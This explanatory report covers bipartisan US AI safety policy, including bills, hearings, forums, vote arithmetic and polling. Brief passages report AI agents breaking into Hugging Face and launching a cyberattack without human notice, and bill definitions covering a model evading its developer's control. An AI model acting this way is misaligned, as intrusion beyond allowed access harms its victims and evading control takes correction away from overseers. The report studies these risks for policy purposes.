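# Bipartisan Work on AI Safety Policy in the United States: Congress, Federal Agencies, States and Think Tanks

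## What do "AI safety" and "bipartisan" mean in American lawmaking?

AI safety means preventing catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whether people misuse a system or lose control of it. Both Democrats and Republicans have sponsored bills on the subject, but Congress has passed almost none of them. Sexton (2026) notes in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the federal government does not regulate the development of the most capable models, while laws in California and New York require incident reports and risk assessments.

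Politicians use both "AI safety" and "bipartisan" loosely. A law on chatbots for children and a law on biological weapons can both be called AI safety laws, and a bill can count as bipartisan with only one sponsor from each party.

### AI safety and the issues next to it

In November 2026, 26 members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group that cannot pass laws. Its founders said they were worried about "catastrophic misuse, loss of control over advanced systems, and threats to national security," according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026).

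Legislation needs something more exact. In the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the largest AI developers, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
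- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

Most AI policy lies outside this definition. Child protection policy deals with harm to minors from chatbots and image generators, and jobs policy deals with workers displaced by AI. Disputes over data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, are mostly about electricity bills, noise and the local environment. Chip-export policy governs which foreign buyers, especially Chinese ones, may get the processors used to train AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) likewise lists frontier model safety separately from data centres, workers' welfare and national security.

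The categories blur in politics, partly because the word "safety" used to cover more. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, points out that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights put discrimination and bias under the heading of safe and effective systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of human extinction from AI, objected to this broad usage in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. He argued that stopping AI from killing everyone and making bank loans fair are different projects that need different names.

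Coalitions also mix these subjects. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined other organisations in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding standards against catastrophic risk (ARI 2026). The signatories included Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, which are better known for their work on children, shoppers and families. Some safety advocates hope, in turn, to add their own clauses to bills on other subjects. For example, a child-safety law might also strengthen the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, or a jobs law might require developers to disclose more about their business. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, argues against this strategy, which rests on the idea that safety advocates who stay in a powerful coalition keep some say in its policies.

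Election results are also hard to interpret, since voters cast one ballot for many reasons and the exit polls asked about AI and data centres together. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* describes the November 2026 results as a clear verdict on data centres and a much less clear one on catastrophic risk. Blocking a data centre in one state may not reduce catastrophic risk, because the developer can build it in another, and better algorithms can make models more capable without any new building.

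### Frontier models and the number 10^26

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A developer trains one by running a program that works through a huge body of data and adjusts the model's weights, a very large set of internal numbers, as it goes. Engineers call the total amount of arithmetic this takes "compute", and Sexton likens it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

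Many bills and laws, including California's and New York's, set their threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need about three years to perform that many. Legislators like the measure because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the finished model, and because models trained with more compute tend to do better on tests. The European Union's threshold is a tenth as high, at 10^25. A House bill to ban artificial superintelligence also uses 10^25, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

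A fixed compute threshold covers more models as the frontier advances. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26. Based on trends at the time, it projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator would then be supervising many models that were no longer near the frontier.

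The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to deal with this by giving a Commerce Department official the power to raise the threshold, and by reserving the heavier duties for companies with large revenues and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. But the official could not lower the compute threshold, and a fixed threshold can miss dangerous models as better training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and may need further legislation. Sexton proposes a definition that officials can adjust according to what models can do. That would follow the danger more closely, though it would give developers less warning of whether the rules will apply to them.

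### How a bill becomes law

Congress has two chambers, a House of Representatives with 435 voting members and a Senate with 100, and both must pass the same text of a bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by Congress's research staff, describes the usual steps but warns that many bills do not follow them.

A member introduces a bill, and colleagues may sign on as cosponsors. The bill goes to the committee that handles its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can consider, and the chair, who always belongs to the majority party, chooses which few the committee will take up. The committee may hold a hearing with witnesses. At a markup, its members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

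In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills come to the floor. Most of those bills go through "suspension of the rules", which limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. For a contested bill, the leaders can instead arrange a special rule that lets it pass with a simple majority.

Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where a minority can block an ordinary bill by refusing to let debate end, a tactic called the filibuster. To overcome it, 16 senators must sign a motion for "cloture", and 60 must vote for it two days of session later. The Senate can then hold a final vote, which needs only a simple majority. Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, notes an exception for budget reconciliation bills, which deal with taxes and spending and can pass with 51 votes. Strict limits on their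 contents make them poorly suited to safety standards.

If the chambers pass different versions, they trade amendments or appoint a joint committee to negotiate a single text. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. If the president does neither, it becomes law unless Congress has adjourned in the meantime, in which case it fails. After a veto, as the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2026) explains, two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber can still enact the bill. Congress rarely overrides a veto. Bills that have not become law lapse when the two-year Congress ends, so their sponsors have to reintroduce them in the next one.

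### Four tests of bipartisanship

"Bipartisan" can describe a bill at any of these stages, and it means something different at each one.

Cosponsorship is the weakest test of bipartisan support, because a member can endorse a bill's idea at little political risk and may never have to vote on it. A committee vote is a stronger test, because the chair has spent scarce time on the bill and members have gone on record about a particular text. A recorded floor vote shows how much of each party supports the bill, while a voice vote leaves no count of who was on which side. Enactment is the only test that changes the law. It requires both chambers to pass the bill, and either the president must accept it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto.

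The FRONTIER Act shows how far apart the first and last tests can be. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, and Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The history in LegiScan's online record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists only its introduction and its referral to two committees, both on that day. By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors, by Crowell & Moring's count, but the agreement behind it appeared to be weakening. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the lead Democrat, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, the lead Republican.

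### Statutes, orders, promises and money

A statute is a bill that Congress has enacted. It binds everyone it covers and stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It rests on powers the president already has, and a later president can revoke it. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes and can usually withdraw.

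Federal oversight of frontier models has so far relied mainly on the two weaker instruments. ArcaMax reported in mid-2026 that President Donald Trump had signed an order establishing voluntary agency reviews of new frontier models. The administration has ruled out mandatory licensing before release. The groups that signed the September letter welcomed companies' voluntary steps towards openness but objected that the companies decide how far those steps go.

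Congress creates a programme or gives an agency its duties through an authorising statute, and supplies the money through a separate appropriations act, usually for one year. It could therefore order the Commerce Department to test every frontier model but provide no funds for the testers. Legislators try to attach other measures to the 12 yearly appropriations bills that fund the government, because those bills have to pass (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era*, 2026). They do the same with the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill. Lau and colleagues describe a push by both parties in November 2026 to add chip-export limits to it.

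### When federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. This is called preemption, and it takes several forms in AI policy.

A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, before the FRONTIER Act, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years.

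Congress can instead indefinitely preempt state law on particular subjects. It then usually adds a savings clause, which lists the state laws that survive. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes both provisions in the FRONTIER Act. Under the bill, states could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risk. They would keep their generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, rules for those who deploy or use AI, and rules on what state governments buy.

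Floor preemption overrides only state laws that are weaker than the federal law and leaves more protective ones in place. Trahan's reported rewrite would work this way. The September letter called for much the same, a strong federal floor that states could build on.

### The vote arithmetic from January 2027

Republicans controlled both chambers when the FRONTIER Act appeared, but Democrats won both in the elections of 3 November 2026. Democrats have 56 seats in the Senate and 260 in the House, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*, and two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December that Republicans are favoured to win. The Senate figure includes independents who sit with the Democrats, according to The National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026). The Democrats' House majority is the largest for either party in more than 30 years, according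 to Lee (2026), in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*. Trump, a Republican, keeps the veto. Just before the vote, he told an interviewer that in a Democratic Congress "I'll become Mr. Veto", though he expected to make deals eventually.

If every member votes and every Democrat votes yes, a bill needs this many Republicans:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
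|---|---|---|---|
| House, special rule | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| House, suspension of the rules | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Senate, cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate, final passage | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Veto override, House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Veto override, Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Wherever Republican votes are needed, each Democrat who votes no raises the number needed by one. Cloture requires three-fifths of the whole Senate, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. An override requires two-thirds of those voting, so if only 94 senators voted, 63 would be enough.

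If Republicans hold 44 Senate seats, Democrats need four Republican votes to reach 60. The New Republic's *Why I'm Nervous as Hell* argues that they will almost never get the fourth, because a Republican who casts the 60th vote for a Democratic priority invites a well-funded primary challenger. The essay's main examples are health care and the minimum wage, which the parties have fought over for years. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes, since AI divides Congress less by party. Wiblin names three Republican senators who have led on the issue, one fewer than needed, and guesses that more are sympathetic.

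A veto is harder to overcome than a filibuster. An override would require votes from a quarter of Senate Republicans and about a sixth of House Republicans. Senate Democrats could abolish the filibuster by a simple majority, though their leader, Chuck Schumer, has not committed either way, and doing so would not change the number of votes needed for an override. An AI safety bill needs four Republican votes in Congress if Trump signs it and 41 if he vetoes it.

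## How did AI safety come to concern both parties?

Some Republicans could plausibly vote for an AI safety bill, because a few senior Republicans have worked on the subject with Democrats since 2023. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 prompted that work. In May 2023 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said the Senate could not have held a hearing on systems like ChatGPT a year earlier, because the public had barely noticed them.

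### The hearing of May 2023

Hawley was the senior Republican on the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it. On 16 May 2023 they questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University.

The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) shows that members of both parties came to AI believing that Congress had handled social media badly and acted too late. Blumenthal, the committee's Democratic chair Dick Durbin and its senior Republican Lindsey Graham all criticised Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. A week before the hearing, the committee had unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children online.

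Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. Altman suggested that the government might license and test models above a certain level of capability. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence, and wanted an agency that could issue and revoke licences for AI developers. Altman and Marcus agreed. Montgomery disagreed and argued for regulating particular uses of AI through existing agencies.

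Most of the early questions had little to do with catastrophe. Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb, then asked about elections and targeted advertising. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about songwriters' rights, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, about false information on polling places. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Altman replied about jobs. After Marcus pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

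So in May 2023 the senators agreed that Congress should act early, but not on which harm it should act against.

Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation on 8 September. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, lists its five pillars:

- a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body
- legal accountability for harms
- national security and international competition
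- transparency
- protection for consumers and children.

Licensing came closest to AI safety in the narrow sense. Altman and Graham had already backed it at the hearing, and CSET's executive director had raised it before a House committee in June. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. In 2026, the two senators were still seeking a vote on a bill from 2025.

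### The Insight Forums and the Roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI. In June 2023 he announced a series of private "AI Insight Forums", which he ran with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. They began with three briefings for senators that summer. The third was the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate. Between September and December they held nine forums with more than 150 outside experts.

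More than 65 senators came to the first forum, on 13 September. The guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Altman, according to the Office of Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Host First “AI Insight Forum” with Tech Leaders* (2023). Union presidents, civil rights leaders and academic researchers also came. Each guest had three minutes to speak, and attendees told Fortune (2023) that Musk and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, raised existential risks. When Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI, every guest raised a hand. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, records that the hosts kept reporters out and did not let senators ask questions. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent".

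The eighth forum, on 6 December, was about catastrophic risk. Its seventeen guests included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, senior staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how people might lose control of AI. Schumer opened by asking each guest for a "p(doom)", the probability of disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities. Bourgon gave a figure in double digits. Several guests answered zero, and Russell noticed that these were almost exactly the people with a financial stake in the industry. Other guests argued that discrimination and disinformation deserved attention first, since they could grow into larger dangers.

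Besides the hosts, Miller lists only two senators who attended any of the session, the Democrats Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla. The national security forum on the same day drew five, one of them a Republican. A week earlier, Young had said that the forums had produced surprisingly little disagreement about the role of government, but agreement is easier when nobody has to vote on a bill. After the last session, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in.

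The four hosts published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 as a 31-page "Roadmap". Its introduction mentions "potential doomsday scenarios", and it has a section on guarding against AI risks. The senators asked companies to test their systems thoroughly and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. They supported funding for the US AI Safety Institute, which was the Commerce Department's new testing centre, and spending of at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation.

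However, they left the hardest safety questions to "the relevant committees." They encouraged the committees to define AGI, estimate how likely and how dangerous it is, and work out when the law should require an evaluation before a model's release. They also asked the committees to consider rules based on what a model can do, but did not propose any.

*The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports two main complaints about the Roadmap, that it focused on innovation and that it lacked detail. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) includes some harsher reactions. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen said the senators were "punting" to committees. The directors of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the forums a "stalling tactic". Many of the other critics cared mainly about civil rights.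 One law professor counted only three uses of the word "bias" in the Roadmap, two of them in the appendix.

The objection most relevant to catastrophic risk is in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology. The institute feared that deferring to committees would delay a law until it was too late to help. It also argued that the four senators contradicted themselves by handing AI back to the committees, since they had formed their group because AI did not fit within any one committee's subject. The institute proposed licensing and independent audits for the most advanced systems, with a single federal authority in charge.

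The senators could fairly reply that they had promised only to complement the committees, which have to process bills anyway. But they could still have sent the committees a draft bill. Because they provided no text or deadline, a committee chair who preferred to do nothing could do so without rejecting a specific proposal.

### The House task force

The House set up its own AI task force in February 2024. Nextgov's *House forms new task force to tackle AI* (2024) reported that it had 24 members, 12 from each party. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was its chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was its co-chair.

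The House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence published its 273-page report on 17 December 2024. In a statement from his office, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for guardrails to stop "bad actors" from exploiting AI. The two parties agreed more easily on misuse than on loss of control, which has no chapter of its own in the report. The task force's members preferred to move in small steps and to regulate AI sector by sector. They saw limited evidence for restricting open models, whose weights anyone can download.

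The report came too late to produce quick results. NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* noted that only a few legislative days remained in the year, and the Congress that had commissioned the report was about to end. Lawfare described it as a starting point for policy in the next Congress. The work still left each party with a member who had spent most of a year on AI policy and had worked closely with a counterpart in the other party.

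### Stronger models and the break-in at Hugging Face

Loss of control, previously a minor topic at a hearing, appeared in the text of a bill in 2025. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced AI systems and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals*, those could include loss of control, a foreign adversary turning a system into a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labour market. The list is broad enough that senators with very different worries could support the bill.

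Other members worked on related issues that year. Durbin and Hawley wanted to make AI companies liable under product safety law. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, published a plan that mainly concerned jobs but raised the possibility of government testing before release. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, sponsored protections for children who use companion chatbots. By contrast, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a bill to let companies seek waivers from federal rules for up to ten years. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to his committee.

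The technology was also changing. In 2023 Altman told senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", good at single tasks and largely under its users' control. By 2026 developers were running AI agents, which carry out long series of tasks without a person supervising each step. California now also required large developers to report serious safety incidents, so outsiders could learn more about what went wrong.

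In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Before then, members of Congress who warned about losing control of AI mostly had to rely on predictions.

On 9 September Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. They cited the break-in as an example of AI systems launching a cyberattack without people noticing or intervening, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Hawley and Blumenthal, who had introduced their testing bill the year before, wrote to congressional leaders that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do.

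### The alarm of September 2026

Early that September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade". Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out about existential risk. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities. Altman, xAI founder Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day.

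The four company leaders' call to slow development went well beyond what Altman had asked for in 2023, a licensing system that would let development continue under supervision. It also made it harder to argue against regulation on the familiar grounds that only people outside the industry take these dangers seriously. Sceptics could still suspect the companies' motives. At the eighth Insight Forum, some guests had discussed whether established developers were using talk of catastrophe to obtain rules that would keep out competitors.

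Members of both parties responded within days. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill, and Lieu promoted one requiring developers to build in a human-operated "kill switch" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Lieu also privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. Two members who had not led earlier safety efforts, the South Carolina Republican Russell Fry and the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses, partly to start work on a federal framework for regulating AI.

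None of this produced a law before the election. The House was about to leave for six weeks, Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed, and President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

### Did incidents or briefings move Congress?

Most of the activity should have begun after July 2026 if incidents prompted legislators to act. If years of briefings had prepared them, the people who led those briefings should also be leading the bills. The table lists the members behind the main efforts that WLRN and Solender described in September 2026, along with their earlier work. A dash means the member had no leading part in the hearing, forums, task force or earlier bills described here.

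| Members | Before July 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Hearing and framework, 2023; testing bill, 2025 | Sought a vote on the testing bill |
| John Thune (R), Klobuchar (D) | AI accountability bill, November 2023 | Began revising that bill |
| Obernolte (R) | Chaired the House task force, 2024; draft bill, June 2026 | Introduced the FRONTIER Act |
| Lori Trahan (D) | Draft bill with Obernolte, June 2026 | Introduced the FRONTIER Act |
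| Lieu (D) | Co-chaired the House task force, 2024 | Introduced the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Cruz (R) | Waiver bill, 2025 | Joined the revision of the Thune-Klobuchar bill |
| Nathaniel Moran (R) | – | Introduced the AI Kill Switch Act |
| Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | – | Announced the Stop Rogue AI Act |
| Fry (R), Subramanyam (D) | – | Began a caucus for small AI businesses |
| Bernie Sanders (I), Greg Casar (D) | – | Announced a ban on superintelligence |

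The break-in cannot have prompted the older efforts. Thune and Klobuchar's bill dates from November 2023 and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill from 2025. Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the FRONTIER Act in June 2026, a month before the break-in, and introduced the bill on 23 July. Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act that same day, in the month of the break-in, so its timing does not show whether the break-in prompted it. Still, a leader of the House task force sponsored each of the two July bills.

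This suggests that preparation mattered, but not the kind that the Insight Forums offered. The first forum, in September 2023, was packed, but only the four hosts and two other senators attended the session on catastrophe. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal is on the list for that day. None of the hosts leads any of the bills that WLRN described three years later. The bills' leaders had more often run a hearing or a task force, or written an earlier bill. It is hard to tell whether that work led to their current bills, because someone who volunteers to chair a task force on AI is probably already interested in AI and might have sponsored a bill anyway.

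Outside groups had also been preparing. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, gathered 15 memos for Congress. Its *New Legislative Proposals to Deploy Artificial Intelligence Strategically* (2024) lists among them a system for reporting AI incidents and an early warning system for AI threats to national security. Such ideas were available two years before the break-in, though this does not show that any member of Congress drew on them.

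Incidents better explain why the newcomers got involved. Gottheimer and Lawler cited the break-in as a reason for their bill, and Fry and Subramanyam acted within about a week of the warnings from AI company staff. The most striking case is Cruz, who in 2025 wanted to excuse companies from federal rules but by September 2026 was helping to revise a bill that, according to a Politico report cited by WLRN, would make developers legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms. This explanation fits Sanders and Casar less well, because they announced their plan on 3 September, after the break-in but before the company leaders' appeals.

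Crises are also when the parties usually cooperate. Solender points to the Congress that sat after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. That Congress passed large bills on infrastructure and semiconductors and the first major gun safety law in decades, all with votes from both parties. In September 2026, the alarm led to letters, announcements and new partnerships, but no floor vote.

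The break-in, the resignation and the company leaders' appeals all came within about ten weeks, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. They also came during an election campaign in which many voters were uneasy about AI, and members may have been responding to voters as much as to the events.

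## Do Republicans and Democrats want the same AI rules, and for the same reasons?

Majorities of both Republican and Democratic voters think the government has done too little to regulate AI, though the Democratic majority is much larger. The parties are further apart on how strict the rules should be and how much government should be involved in enforcing them. Their supporters also often worry about different dangers.

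Polls on AI are easy to misread. Someone can worry about AI without wanting regulation, or want regulation but dislike a particular rule. People can also hold any of these views without voting on them. Pollsters call an issue salient when it affects how people vote.

### What voters told the pollsters

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, has the most detailed academic figures. The centre surveyed 1,320 adults from a randomly recruited panel between 16 June and 19 July 2026. It asked whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or about the right amount to regulate AI. Overall, 68% chose too little and 8% too much.

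Other polls found that most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, put the share at 64% of adults in September, with another 27% saying the pace was about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put it at 63%. Pew had also asked in June 2025 how people felt about AI's growing use in daily life, and *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reported that concern outweighed excitement in both parties.

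Fewer polls ask about a specific rule. In February, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked 2,509 adults about several proposals, including a new federal agency to monitor AI programs and "enforce regulation" (*Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, 2026). The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked whether the government should formally review the most capable models before developers release them widely, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*

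| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited | 51% | 50% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| AP-NORC in the Los Angeles Times, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
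| AI Policy Institute in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram | Support formal review before release | 76% | 64% |
| Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | Support a new federal AI agency | 85% | 79% |

The parties are closer on the two proposed rules than on whether the government has done too little. One possible explanation is that the Annenberg question is about the government's performance, and some Republicans may be reluctant to fault a Republican president. They can answer a question about a future agency without judging the president.

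The Maryland figures probably overstate how much the parties agree. The researchers picked proposals that had already won support from both parties in earlier surveys, and they drew respondents from panels that people volunteer to join. But support in their surveys seems to hold up when people read opposing arguments. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), 1,202 adults read arguments for and against each proposal before answering. Afterwards, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats wanted AI that makes important decisions, such as those on loans, jobs or medical care, to pass a government test before anyone uses it. But that rule protects consumers and has little to do with frontier models. The AI Policy Institute asked a question closer to the FRONTIER Act and similar bills, and Republican support was 64%.

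The wording of a poll question can make the public look radical or cautious about AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter controls, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until safety is proven. In a September 2026 YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few wanted AI stopped completely, and more wanted it slowed down. The same person could give both answers, since a conditional pause sounds milder than a permanent stop. A senator could cite the first poll to support a ban on superintelligence and the second to oppose it.

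Poll results also depend on the answers offered. When Annenberg asked in February and March whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulation, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and a third were unsure. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll that gave 1,001 registered voters a longer list, from which 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

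Neither party has won the public's trust on AI. In April, Fox News (2026) found voters almost evenly split on which party would handle it better, with 51% choosing the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. When AP-NORC let people choose neither party, about four in ten did, and only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own party. Few voters yet see AI as an issue that belongs to the other party, which gives members of Congress some room to work together.

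### Did AI decide votes in November 2026?

After the midterms, Crowell & Moring cited an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said much the same, and they read the result as a mandate to act on AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes a similar result but refers only to "AI data centers", a narrower topic.

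A question that asks about both subjects at once cannot measure concern about safety alone, because a voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of rogue AI agents would give the same answer.

Other evidence suggests that safety was a small part of the anger about data centres. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, who were asked whether they opposed a data centre in their community and could explain why in their own words. Opposition was 65% overall, 76% among Democrats and 52% among Republicans. The most common reason was the environment, at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%, while 10% cited utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry, and many of them may not have been thinking of catastrophe.

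Voters can also call several issues "major" at once. CBS News noted that data centres were not the most important issue, and its *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributed the result to the economy and disapproval of Trump. Most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby, yet they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

The August researchers found that opponents of data centres were more likely to back Democrats, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey cannot show whether the opposition or the support for Democrats came first. Some people may have turned against data centres because the candidates they already liked had done so.

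The 56% is best read as an upper limit on the share who voted mainly on catastrophic risk. It presumably includes everyone who did, but it also includes many people who voted mainly on other issues. An exit poll could give a better estimate by asking about catastrophic risk separately and having voters rank it against prices, immigration and other issues.

### Different reasons for the same vote

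Protecting children and jobs appeals to both parties. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI* reports that 87% of voters wanted tests of how AI systems affect children and families, almost the same as the 88% who wanted tests for national security. Annenberg's summer survey found that 66% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans expected AI to harm children's online safety over the next ten years, and that 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected it to harm employment.

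People often hold several of these worries together. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that job losses were the "No. 1 concern", citing self-driving trucks running day and night, and then brought up the killer robots in *The Terminator*. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

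Democrats now seem to distrust large technology companies more than Republicans do. A reputation survey covered by The Washington Times (2026) found that the parties viewed AI companies similarly in 2024, but that Democrats have since become much more hostile and Republicans more positive. Gallup (2026) found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier, and that Republicans were the most trusting group. Elizabeth Warren recently argued that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed why Congress must pass laws. Hawley's distrust of the industry is therefore less typical of Republican voters than it may look, but it has made him a natural partner for Democrats. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, want companies to be liable when their AI agents hack someone.

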